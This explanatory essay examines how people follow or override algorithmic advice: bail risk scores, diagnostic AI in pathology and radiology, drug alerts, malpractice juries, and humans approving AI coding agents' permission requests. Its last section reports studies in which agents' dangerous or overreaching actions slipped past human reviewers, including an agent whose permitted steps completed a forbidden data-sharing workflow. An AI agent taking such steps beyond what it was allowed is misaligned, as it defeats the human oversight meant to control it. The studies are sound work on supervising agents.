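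Recommendations may have a similar effect outside the courts. Albright describes a study by Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the two effects.

### Following a label without believing it

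A judge can be blamed for overriding a recommendation that would have protected her if she had followed it. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a general model of this problem. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as jailing, and a risky one, such as release. She and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. She agrees with the algorithm's designer about how harmful each error is, but suffers an extra loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, which makes the recommendation a default.

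The extra loss, W in the override threshold formula, may come from an audit, bad publicity or, for a doctor, a lawsuit. It may also be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure both, so that an error made by overriding the advice hurts more than the same error made by following it.

Suppose a judge faces no blame if she releases someone without a recommendation and he misbehaves, but a penalty of 100 if she does so against a recommendation to detain. The tool labels a defendant high risk, partly because he once missed a court date, and estimates a 40% chance of misconduct. The judge has learned that he was in hospital that day and puts the chance at 15%.

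If the judge jails the defendant, the expected loss is 85% of 20, or 17. If she releases him, it is 15% of 80, or 12, so release is the better decision. But the penalty raises her own loss from 80 to 180, which makes her expected loss from release 15% of 180, or 27, so she jails him. She followed the label although she thought it was wrong, so automation bias did not cause her decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never reduces adherence and never improves decisions from the designer's point of view. The penalty does the most harm in uncertain cases. If a judge is certain how a defendant will behave, she has no reason to fear an error, so the penalty doesn't affect her decision. In some settings with the penalty, people make worse decisions with any recommendation than with none, which cannot happen without the penalty if they interpret the recommendation correctly.

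### When to withhold a recommendation

The designer can reduce the damage by giving the more intimidating recommendation less often. If judges are afraid to override a recommendation to detain, the tool should recommend release in some borderline cases where its prediction slightly favours detention. Good advice can therefore differ from what the algorithm would decide alone, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also found for sequences of decisions.

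Another option is for the tool to make no recommendation in uncertain cases. For example, a group of borderline defendants might have an average risk of 25%, which is above the 20% threshold, so the tool recommends detention. The judge can tell that half of them have a risk of 15% and the other half 35%. Afraid of the penalty, she jails them all, with an average loss of 15. If the tool makes no recommendation, she releases the safer half, and the average loss falls to 12.5.

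The judge still learns from the lack of a recommendation that the case is borderline. Withholding recommendations would make less sense for a group of defendants with an average risk of 60%. She would jail nearly all of them anyway, so the penalty would distort few decisions, and without the recommendations she would lose useful information.

Some experimental evidence supports this approach. In their later paper on human–AI complementarity, McLaughlin and Spiess cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people relied more on advice when they received it only some of the time. McLaughlin and Spiess also asked online participants to make 25 hiring decisions each, and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. With this algorithm, they outperformed both people without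 advice and the best algorithm on its own. The hiring decisions were hypothetical, so participants were not accountable for bad ones.

In a real court, withholding a recommendation may not help, because judges fear blame even without one. With the blame in the second row of the table, a judge releases only defendants whose risk is below 10%, so she would jail both halves of the borderline group whether the tool recommended detention or made no recommendation. A recommendation to release would work better, because it would raise her threshold to 17% and she would release the safer half. Before choosing to withhold recommendations, a state could check how harshly its judges treat borderline defendants without them.

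### Do judges' overrides improve decisions?

When a judge jails a defendant the algorithm would have released, it is hard to tell whether the override was right, because a defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a new crime outside. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city that assigns bail cases to judges more or less at random.

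The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, the study estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient will match it on this measure. Her result will be better or worse only if she releases different people than the algorithm would at the same rate.

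Some of the people in that lowest-scoring 70% were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They did this by comparing judges who received similar mixes of defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain score, and 12% of those released misbehave. Another releases 90%, and 13.5% misbehave. Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 15%. The researchers repeated this for many score cut-offs, and got similar results when they extended the line in other ways.

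On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified the better judges from their adherence rates. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

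The best judges seem to have differed from the rest in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. A ban on overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but stop the best ones from using what they know. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to consider the same factors, though they did not test whether this works.

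Fear of blame may explain some of the bad overrides. The weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues think these judges overreacted to an event that gave them little information about the next defendant. Albright suggests that such events may also make judges fear greater scrutiny. If so, training judges to assess risk would address only part of the problem.

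### Aims that the score leaves out

A judge who overrides a score may have a different aim rather than a worse prediction. Kentucky's score combined missed court dates and new arrests, but a judge might reasonably be more lenient towards someone likely to forget a hearing than towards someone likely to hurt a neighbour. She might also consider that a defendant will lose his job if he stays in jail. The score does not determine how to weigh the harm of jailing someone against the harm of a missed hearing.

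*Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, found that Virginia judges differed widely in how they used risk assessments in sentencing and disagreed about whether they should use them. Some critics object to the tools altogether. Pilar Weiss of the Community Justice Exchange, an advocacy group, told The Intercept that they were "flawed, racist, classist tools". On that view, a judge who overrides a recommendation may be correcting an injustice.

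Angelova and colleagues considered this possibility. The law in the city they studied allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues other aims is breaking the rules, even if her reasons are humane. The researchers also repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and then weighting each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. The results were similar each time, and also within groups of defendants with the same race, age, education or charge severity.

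This makes it unlikely that different aims explain most of the poor results, at least in that city. Some overrides may still have been justified, since a judge may care about something that none of these measures captures, such as a defendant's children.

The argument about aims is stronger in Kentucky, where the legislature set the cut-off far above what judges had been using. A judge there could accept that a defendant with 12 points was less risky than one with 15, and still think both too risky to release. She would be disagreeing with the legislature about policy, so data on misconduct could not show that she was wrong.

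Kentucky's requirement that judges give a reason could have helped separate these cases, but "flight risk" explains little about why a judge overrode the recommendation. The score already included the risk of missing court, so the phrase does not show whether the judge knew something new about the defendant, disagreed with the cut-off or feared bad publicity. Fuller explanations would provide better evidence but would add work to every override, including justified ones.

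## Doctors, diagnostic AI and the fear of being sued

A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning and misses a brain bleed may be sued. Fear of a lawsuit gives her a reason to follow the AI even when she thinks it is wrong, and to order another scan just in case.

Most experiments on how doctors use AI leave out the threat of lawsuits, so they show how doctors treat a machine's advice when nobody will blame them. In these experiments, doctors gave up some correct judgements because an AI disagreed, but they also ignored a lot of advice that would have helped. By contrast, doctors often dismiss most of the drug-safety alerts in prescribing software, an older technology.

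### Estimating how much of a sample is tumour

Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long. If the share is too low, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work with such samples, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. More than half had over 15 years' experience. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates for the same images with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working image-recognition model, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

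The researchers measured two effects, *automation bias* and *anchoring*. They counted automation bias when a pathologist's own estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the AI's estimate and the pathologist's aided estimate were both on the wrong side. Anchoring is a pull towards the AI's number, whether or not it changes the decision. Suppose the true share is 20%, a pathologist working alone estimates 20%, and the AI then estimates 40%. If she moves to 23%, she has anchored but would still decide correctly about the test. If she moves to 30%, she has also shown automation bias. If the true share were 35% instead, the same pull would have improved her estimate.

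Pathologists went from right to wrong after wrong advice in 38 of 560 aided judgements, or about 7%, and from wrong to right after correct advice in 29. For the DNA test, what matters is whether an estimate falls on the correct side of 25%. By that measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The estimates still got closer to the truth on average, with the error falling from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

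The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including many in which this kind of error couldn't occur because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Wrong advice must have reversed a higher share of the judgements in which the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* doesn't report how many of these there were, but if there were 150, for example, wrong advice would have reversed 25% of them.

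Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day might well say 27% two weeks later, unprompted. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

### Anchoring and the ten-second countdown

When pathologists made their estimates with the AI's help, they gave its number a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on roughly 29%. That is a sensible compromise if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist and tends to make different mistakes.

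Pathologists also seem to have known, to some extent, when to rely on the AI. Its number had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their earlier estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But this gap may exaggerate their judgement, because anyone who makes an unusually bad first estimate will probably do better the second time anyway, and will then appear to have moved towards an accurate AI.

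Pathologists gave the AI somewhat more weight under the countdown, but they were no more likely to reverse a correct judgement after wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. In these cases, the errors were larger under the countdown, with the aided estimate off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. The errors varied a lot, and by a rough calculation the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be chance. A larger error also may not change the decision about sequencing. If the true share is 20%, an estimate of 45% leads to the same mistake as one of 30%. The size of the error could matter more when a pathologist estimates how much cancer remains after treatment.

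More experienced participants relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident during the aided round relied on it more. Relying less helps only when the AI is wrong, and experienced pathologists may also have ignored some good advice.

### Earlier evidence from radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. As in the pathology experiment, experience seems to have partly protected people from bad advice.

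These figures are the share of answers that were correct, while the 7% is the share of recorded judgements that radiologists reversed. The figures look far worse than the 7%, but the two can't be compared directly.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists in their study gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information, and on average the predictions did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had looked at the same X-ray and might have been misled by the same shadow. This mistake could affect pathologists too, since averaging their judgment with an AI's helps much less if both tend to be wrong about the same images.

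### Advice from language models

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

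The researchers offered half of the doctors ChatGPT's original recommendations and the other half a set with errors planted in three of the six. Doctors offered the original recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered the altered set. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, doctors offered the altered set got about 62% right on the other three.

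Even after a 20-hour course, doctors in the trial did worse with wrong AI recommendations than with correct ones. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. It also had no group working without AI. If doctors working alone would also have got 62% of those cases right, the wrong recommendations did no harm, and the doctors who received them only missed out on useful help. The abstract attributes the whole difference to automation bias, which the design can't establish.

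In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease before seeing an answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors could then change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

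| Who was right at first | Decisions | What the doctor did next |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | 171 | Switched to the right answer in 110 (64%) |
| Only the doctor | 48 | Gave up the right answer in 17 (35%) |

The 17 reversals in the second row are 35% of the cases in which wrong advice could have reversed a right answer, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. The 7% in the pathology experiment is also a share of all decisions.

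Doctors made more errors by ignoring CORA than by following it. They failed to adopt its right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer to follow it 17 times. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so these doctors would have scored higher if they had always copied its answer.

Chanda and colleagues are most concerned about the citations. When doctors thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, but they also abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

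Doctors still had good reason to follow CORA when a source seemed to support its answer. In those cases, when only one of the two was right, CORA was right 121 times and the doctor 23. Without apparent support, CORA was right 50 times and the doctor 25. Some of the 15 reversals count as over-reliance only if the doctor could have noticed that the source didn't really support the answer. The connection may also run the other way, since a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously.

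These were exam questions, where every mistake counts equally. In a clinic, missing a melanoma is far worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, so a doctor may be right to reject advice that would improve her exam score.

When an AI is very accurate, harmful reversals are rare because it makes few errors for doctors to adopt. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided observations. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist did worse by adopting the AI's error, which is 10% of the AI's mistakes but only 0.2% of all observations. A hospital that tracked only the 0.2% might not notice if its pathologists stopped checking the AI altogether, because the figure could not exceed 2.3% even if they copied every mistake.

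Other trials suggest that giving doctors a good model doesn't reliably make them as good as the model. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although it did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. If that holds more widely, doctors can form their own view first and still benefit from the advice, though they may take longer.

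### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Drug-safety alerts warn doctors about problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of medicines. They usually follow fixed rules, so they are not evidence about diagnostic AI. But they interrupt prescriptions for real patients, which makes them a useful comparison with studies that use exam questions and stored images.

Override rates varied widely between the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, as did the share of overrides judged appropriate. More recent hospital figures show that override rates also vary with the kind of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from one specialist hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels.

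| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The system intercepted 33% of the prescriptions it flagged, but this average doesn't represent any of the three alert levels. Hospitals tend to reserve stricter alerts for more serious dangers, so doctors may have had better reasons to obey them. But the level itself probably matters too. After the hospital downgraded alerts about drugs prescribed for the wrong condition to reminders, those prescriptions became more likely to go through. In the override threshold, a stricter level raises K, the fixed burden of any override.

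Doctors do follow some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear the drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) between 2020 and 2024, and the override rate in 2024 was 40%.

Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% for other patients. If a patient has already taken the drug, the doctor can ask whether it caused any trouble, which the alert may not take into account. The answer doesn't prove that the patient can keep taking it safely. Renewing an earlier prescription is also the easy option, so the overrides could reflect either knowledge or habit.

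### False alarms and interruptions

Useless alerts can make it reasonable to ignore useful ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts for each patient admitted, of which 92% were clinically insignificant. That leaves about four useful alerts per patient. At ten seconds per alert, a doctor would spend eight minutes on each patient's alerts, or about two minutes for each useful one.

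She could instead dismiss all the alerts unread. If an alert has a 92% chance of being wrong and there are no penalties, then by the formula for the override threshold, overriding it is the better choice unless ignoring a true alert is more than 11.5 times as harmful as obeying a false one. Ignoring a true alert may not be that harmful for a minor interaction between two drugs, but it certainly is for a severe allergy, and someone who has learned to dismiss alerts on sight won't notice which kind she has received. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them.

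Some false alarms are avoidable. A patient's record may list an allergy to a drug that she has since taken without trouble. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for alerts triggered by such records. It warns that false alarms can get doctors into the habit of overriding alerts, which leads them to miss true ones.

Even correct alerts compete with other interruptions. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described pagers, emails, WhatsApp messages, telephone calls and colleagues in the doorway. One said that people gave system alerts low priority because they assumed that "if it's automated, then it's not as pressing". This is the reverse of automation bias. Staff thought messages from people were more urgent, but did not necessarily think the alerts were wrong.

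In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the people responsible for hospital policy, who choose the alerts, said that safety leaders had little tolerance for an alert that failed to appear. They thought too few alerts were riskier than too many. When an alert fails to appear, the failure is visible and someone may have to explain it, whereas an unnecessary alert wastes a few seconds of somebody else's time. But once doctors override most alerts, adding another may make patients less safe.

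### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Doctors in the United States can lose a malpractice case if they owed the patient a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused harm. A jury often decides whether the care was reasonable. If jurors think a radiologist should have followed the AI's recommendation, malpractice liability adds to W, the penalty for an override that proves wrong.

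Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, she had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but participants learned different things about the AI.

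| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI has found is therefore worse off in front of a jury than one who had no AI. Bernstein thinks people imagine that AI "gets everything perfect". The third row fits this explanation, because jurors were more forgiving once they knew that the AI made mistakes.

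Blaming her more is somewhat reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But jurors judge her knowing that the warning was right, which she didn't know at the time. If 19 in 20 of the AI's warnings were false, dismissing one after a careful look could be good practice, but a patient whose warning was correct would still have a strong case in front of these jurors.

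The same group then tested whether a radiologist could protect herself by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she read it both before and after. The lower figure is close to the share who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment.

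Her conclusion was wrong both times, so jurors were responding to how much care she seemed to take. A second reading may improve accuracy, but this experiment did not measure that. A second reading also takes time, and the patient in the hypothetical case was waiting for a decision about t-PA, a stroke drug that is dangerous if there is bleeding. Requiring two readings of every scan would protect a hospital's radiologists but make all its patients wait longer.

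### Does the law punish doctors who follow AI?

Legal scholars had worried instead that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI might be at greater legal risk, because courts usually compare a doctor's decision with standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults. A larger group of researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and German doctors. Germany is a useful comparison because its courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than lay juries.

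*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports the repeat study. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended one of the doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

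| The doctor's decision | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints the German doctors' third figure as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

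All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it, but the choice made little difference when the advice was non-standard. A doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and ordinary practice, and comparing doctors who gave the same dose helps separate the two effects. Among Americans, the standard dose scored 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. The non-standard dose scored 5.16 and 4.74 respectively. The AI's agreement raised the score by 0.42 points for either dose, more than the 0.29 points gained by keeping to standard care.

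The differences are modest, and even the least popular decision had an average rating above the midpoint. A doctor with a good reason to override an AI would not necessarily lose a lawsuit. But the results give her some legal reason to follow AI advice and none to avoid it.

### From blame to extra scans

Putting the possible harms in dollars makes it easier to see how liability could change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose an AI flags an abnormality that she thinks is probably harmless. She can dismiss the warning or order another scan. The scan costs $1,000, including the inconvenience to the patient, and missing a real abnormality does $50,000 of harm. If she considers only these losses, she should order the scan when the chance of a real abnormality is above 2% (1,000/50,000).

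She may also think about a lawsuit. The average payment in American radiology cases from 2010 to 2025 was $344,197, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. We assume that one in five missed abnormalities leads to a trial, that the jurors' percentages above are her chances of losing, and that losing would be as bad for her as paying the whole sum herself. An insurer would usually pay, but she might lose her reputation and sleep badly for years.

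| What the radiologist considers | Expected legal loss from a miss | Orders the scan if the chance of an abnormality is above |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scan and the patient | None | 2.0% |
| Also a lawsuit, after reading the scan twice | $36,000 | 1.2% |
| Also a lawsuit, after reading it once | $51,000 | 1.0% |

Now suppose the radiologist receives 1,000 warnings, each with a 1.5% chance of being right. She would dismiss them all if she didn't fear a lawsuit, but because she does, she orders 1,000 scans, which cost $1 million. The scans find 15 abnormalities and prevent $750,000 of harm, so patients and insurers are $250,000 worse off, while she avoids an expected legal loss of about $770,000.

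In this example, ordinary liability accounts for most of the drop in the threshold. The extra blame for contradicting an AI after a single reading lowers it only from 1.2% to 1.0%, so reading every scan twice would protect her in court but prevent few unnecessary scans.

But an ignored warning may also make a lawsuit more likely, because it gives the patient's lawyer a record that the problem had been spotted. If ignoring a warning raised the chance of a trial from 20% to 60%, the threshold after a single reading would fall to 0.5%. The juror experiments cannot show how large this effect is, because they begin with a patient who is already suing.

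Researcher Grayson Baird thinks doctors face real pressure to agree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He argues that when doctors give in to this pressure, patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

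His argument is plausible, but the experiments measured what jurors would do, not what radiologists do. They also simplified the trials, since real jurors hear from expert witnesses and argue with one another. Most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury. To find out whether blame leads to more scans, researchers would need to compare how many scans radiologists order after an AI warning under different levels of legal risk.

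Some of those extra scans might be worthwhile. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study kept a wrong answer far more often than they gave up a right one, and a radiologist could also underestimate an AI. If she puts the chance of an abnormality at 1.5% when it is really 3%, fear of a lawsuit leads her to order a scan that the patient needs. With an AI that gives many false warnings, the same fear would mostly produce unnecessary scans.

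## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks, whereas a radiologist's AI only gives an opinion about a scan. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, reads files, edits them and runs commands on the engineer's computer, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It can stop and ask for permission before a step that might do harm. The proposed step is then the recommendation, and refusing it is an override.

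*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes how approval works in its coding agent, Claude Code. Under manual approval, the agent reads and searches files freely but asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Like a Patriot battery that fires only with an operator's consent, it then waits for a person to answer. Each request delays the work, because the agent sits idle and the engineer has to stop what she was doing. One engineer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

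### How long reviewing takes

Suppose an engineer runs four agents at once, and each makes 30 requests an hour. Both figures are invented. The time she needs is:

**minutes of review per hour = requests per hour × seconds per review / 60**

The review times below come from two experiments described later in this section. The last column assumes 20 hours of use a week, the average Anthropic gives for Claude Code users.

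| How she reviews each request | Seconds per request | Review per hour | Review per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a plain description of the action | 7.9 | 16 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| Reads an ordinary approval prompt | 16.3 | 33 minutes | 10.9 hours |
| Reads a summary of the consequences | 33.2 | 66 minutes | 22.1 hours |

In the last row, she needs more than an hour to review each hour of the agents' work. The agents would have to wait for her, and she would do nothing but review. She can run fewer agents, spend less time on each request, or have the agents ask less often.

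### What users do

Many users seem to approve almost every request an agent makes or to switch off its permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

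Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle AI agents' requests for approval. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true rates of carelessness may be higher.

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, as The Decoder reports. Over the same range, users went from interrupting about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while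 experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes (quoted in The Greek Courier, 2026) that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have got round to changing a setting they never wanted. People who dislike working this way may also have stopped long before their 750th session.

Interrupting is a good way to stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but an agent may finish deleting a database before anyone notices.

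### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A 97% approval rate, like any adherence rate, doesn't show whether people refuse the right requests. If 30 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the harmful requests on average.

Anthropic suspects that users approve commands without paying enough attention, partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. But people could read plans and commands with equal care and still reject far more plans, because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to run some tests, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision.

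Somebody with enough time has to examine a random sample of approved requests afterwards to find out whether the proposals are good. An employer can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this and suggest tracking how long reviews take. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewers may be tired or may have become more skilled, so it is more revealing to check whether a reviewer slows down for complicated requests or asks for more information when the stakes rise.

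Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people know they are judged by it. An engineer who knows that her boss times her reviews can make them look longer by leaving the prompt open while she does something else.

### Planted errors

Anthropic has run the largest published test with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked with an AI agent in a test environment and did not know which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

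Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably explains some of that drop, but it can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on.

Anthropic published this result to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so engineers at work may do better. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which matters because a tester who refused every command would catch every error.

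Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied dangers that are harder to see. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only someone who knows what the agent copied several steps earlier can tell that the request breaks the user's instruction.

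Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 32.5% when shown the full history in chronological order. A summary that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect reduced this to 24.2%, although the difference between the summary and the full history could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts rather than from summarizing them. Approval of safe requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the summary.

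In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action took 142 seconds in total and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests that people stopped |
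|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people who see a bad request every minute or so have good reason to stay alert. Bad requests are probably much rarer in ordinary work, so the first row is the better guide to it.

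Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. When every action needed approval, 88% of participants let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many travellers would welcome that. Only 35% of participants let it read their private messages.

### Does approving make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's work all day stop reading closely and, through lack of practice, lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train the next version of the agent on those approvals, its proposals may become easy to approve rather than good.

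One argument is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. A counterargument is that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user authorises actions while a long plan is still unfolding.

The evidence so far supports the first part of their argument better than the second. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but that doesn't show whether people lose skill over months. Salerno's respondents who became less careful may have been reacting sensibly to an agent that had proved reliable. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that at least some of them are still watching what the agent does.

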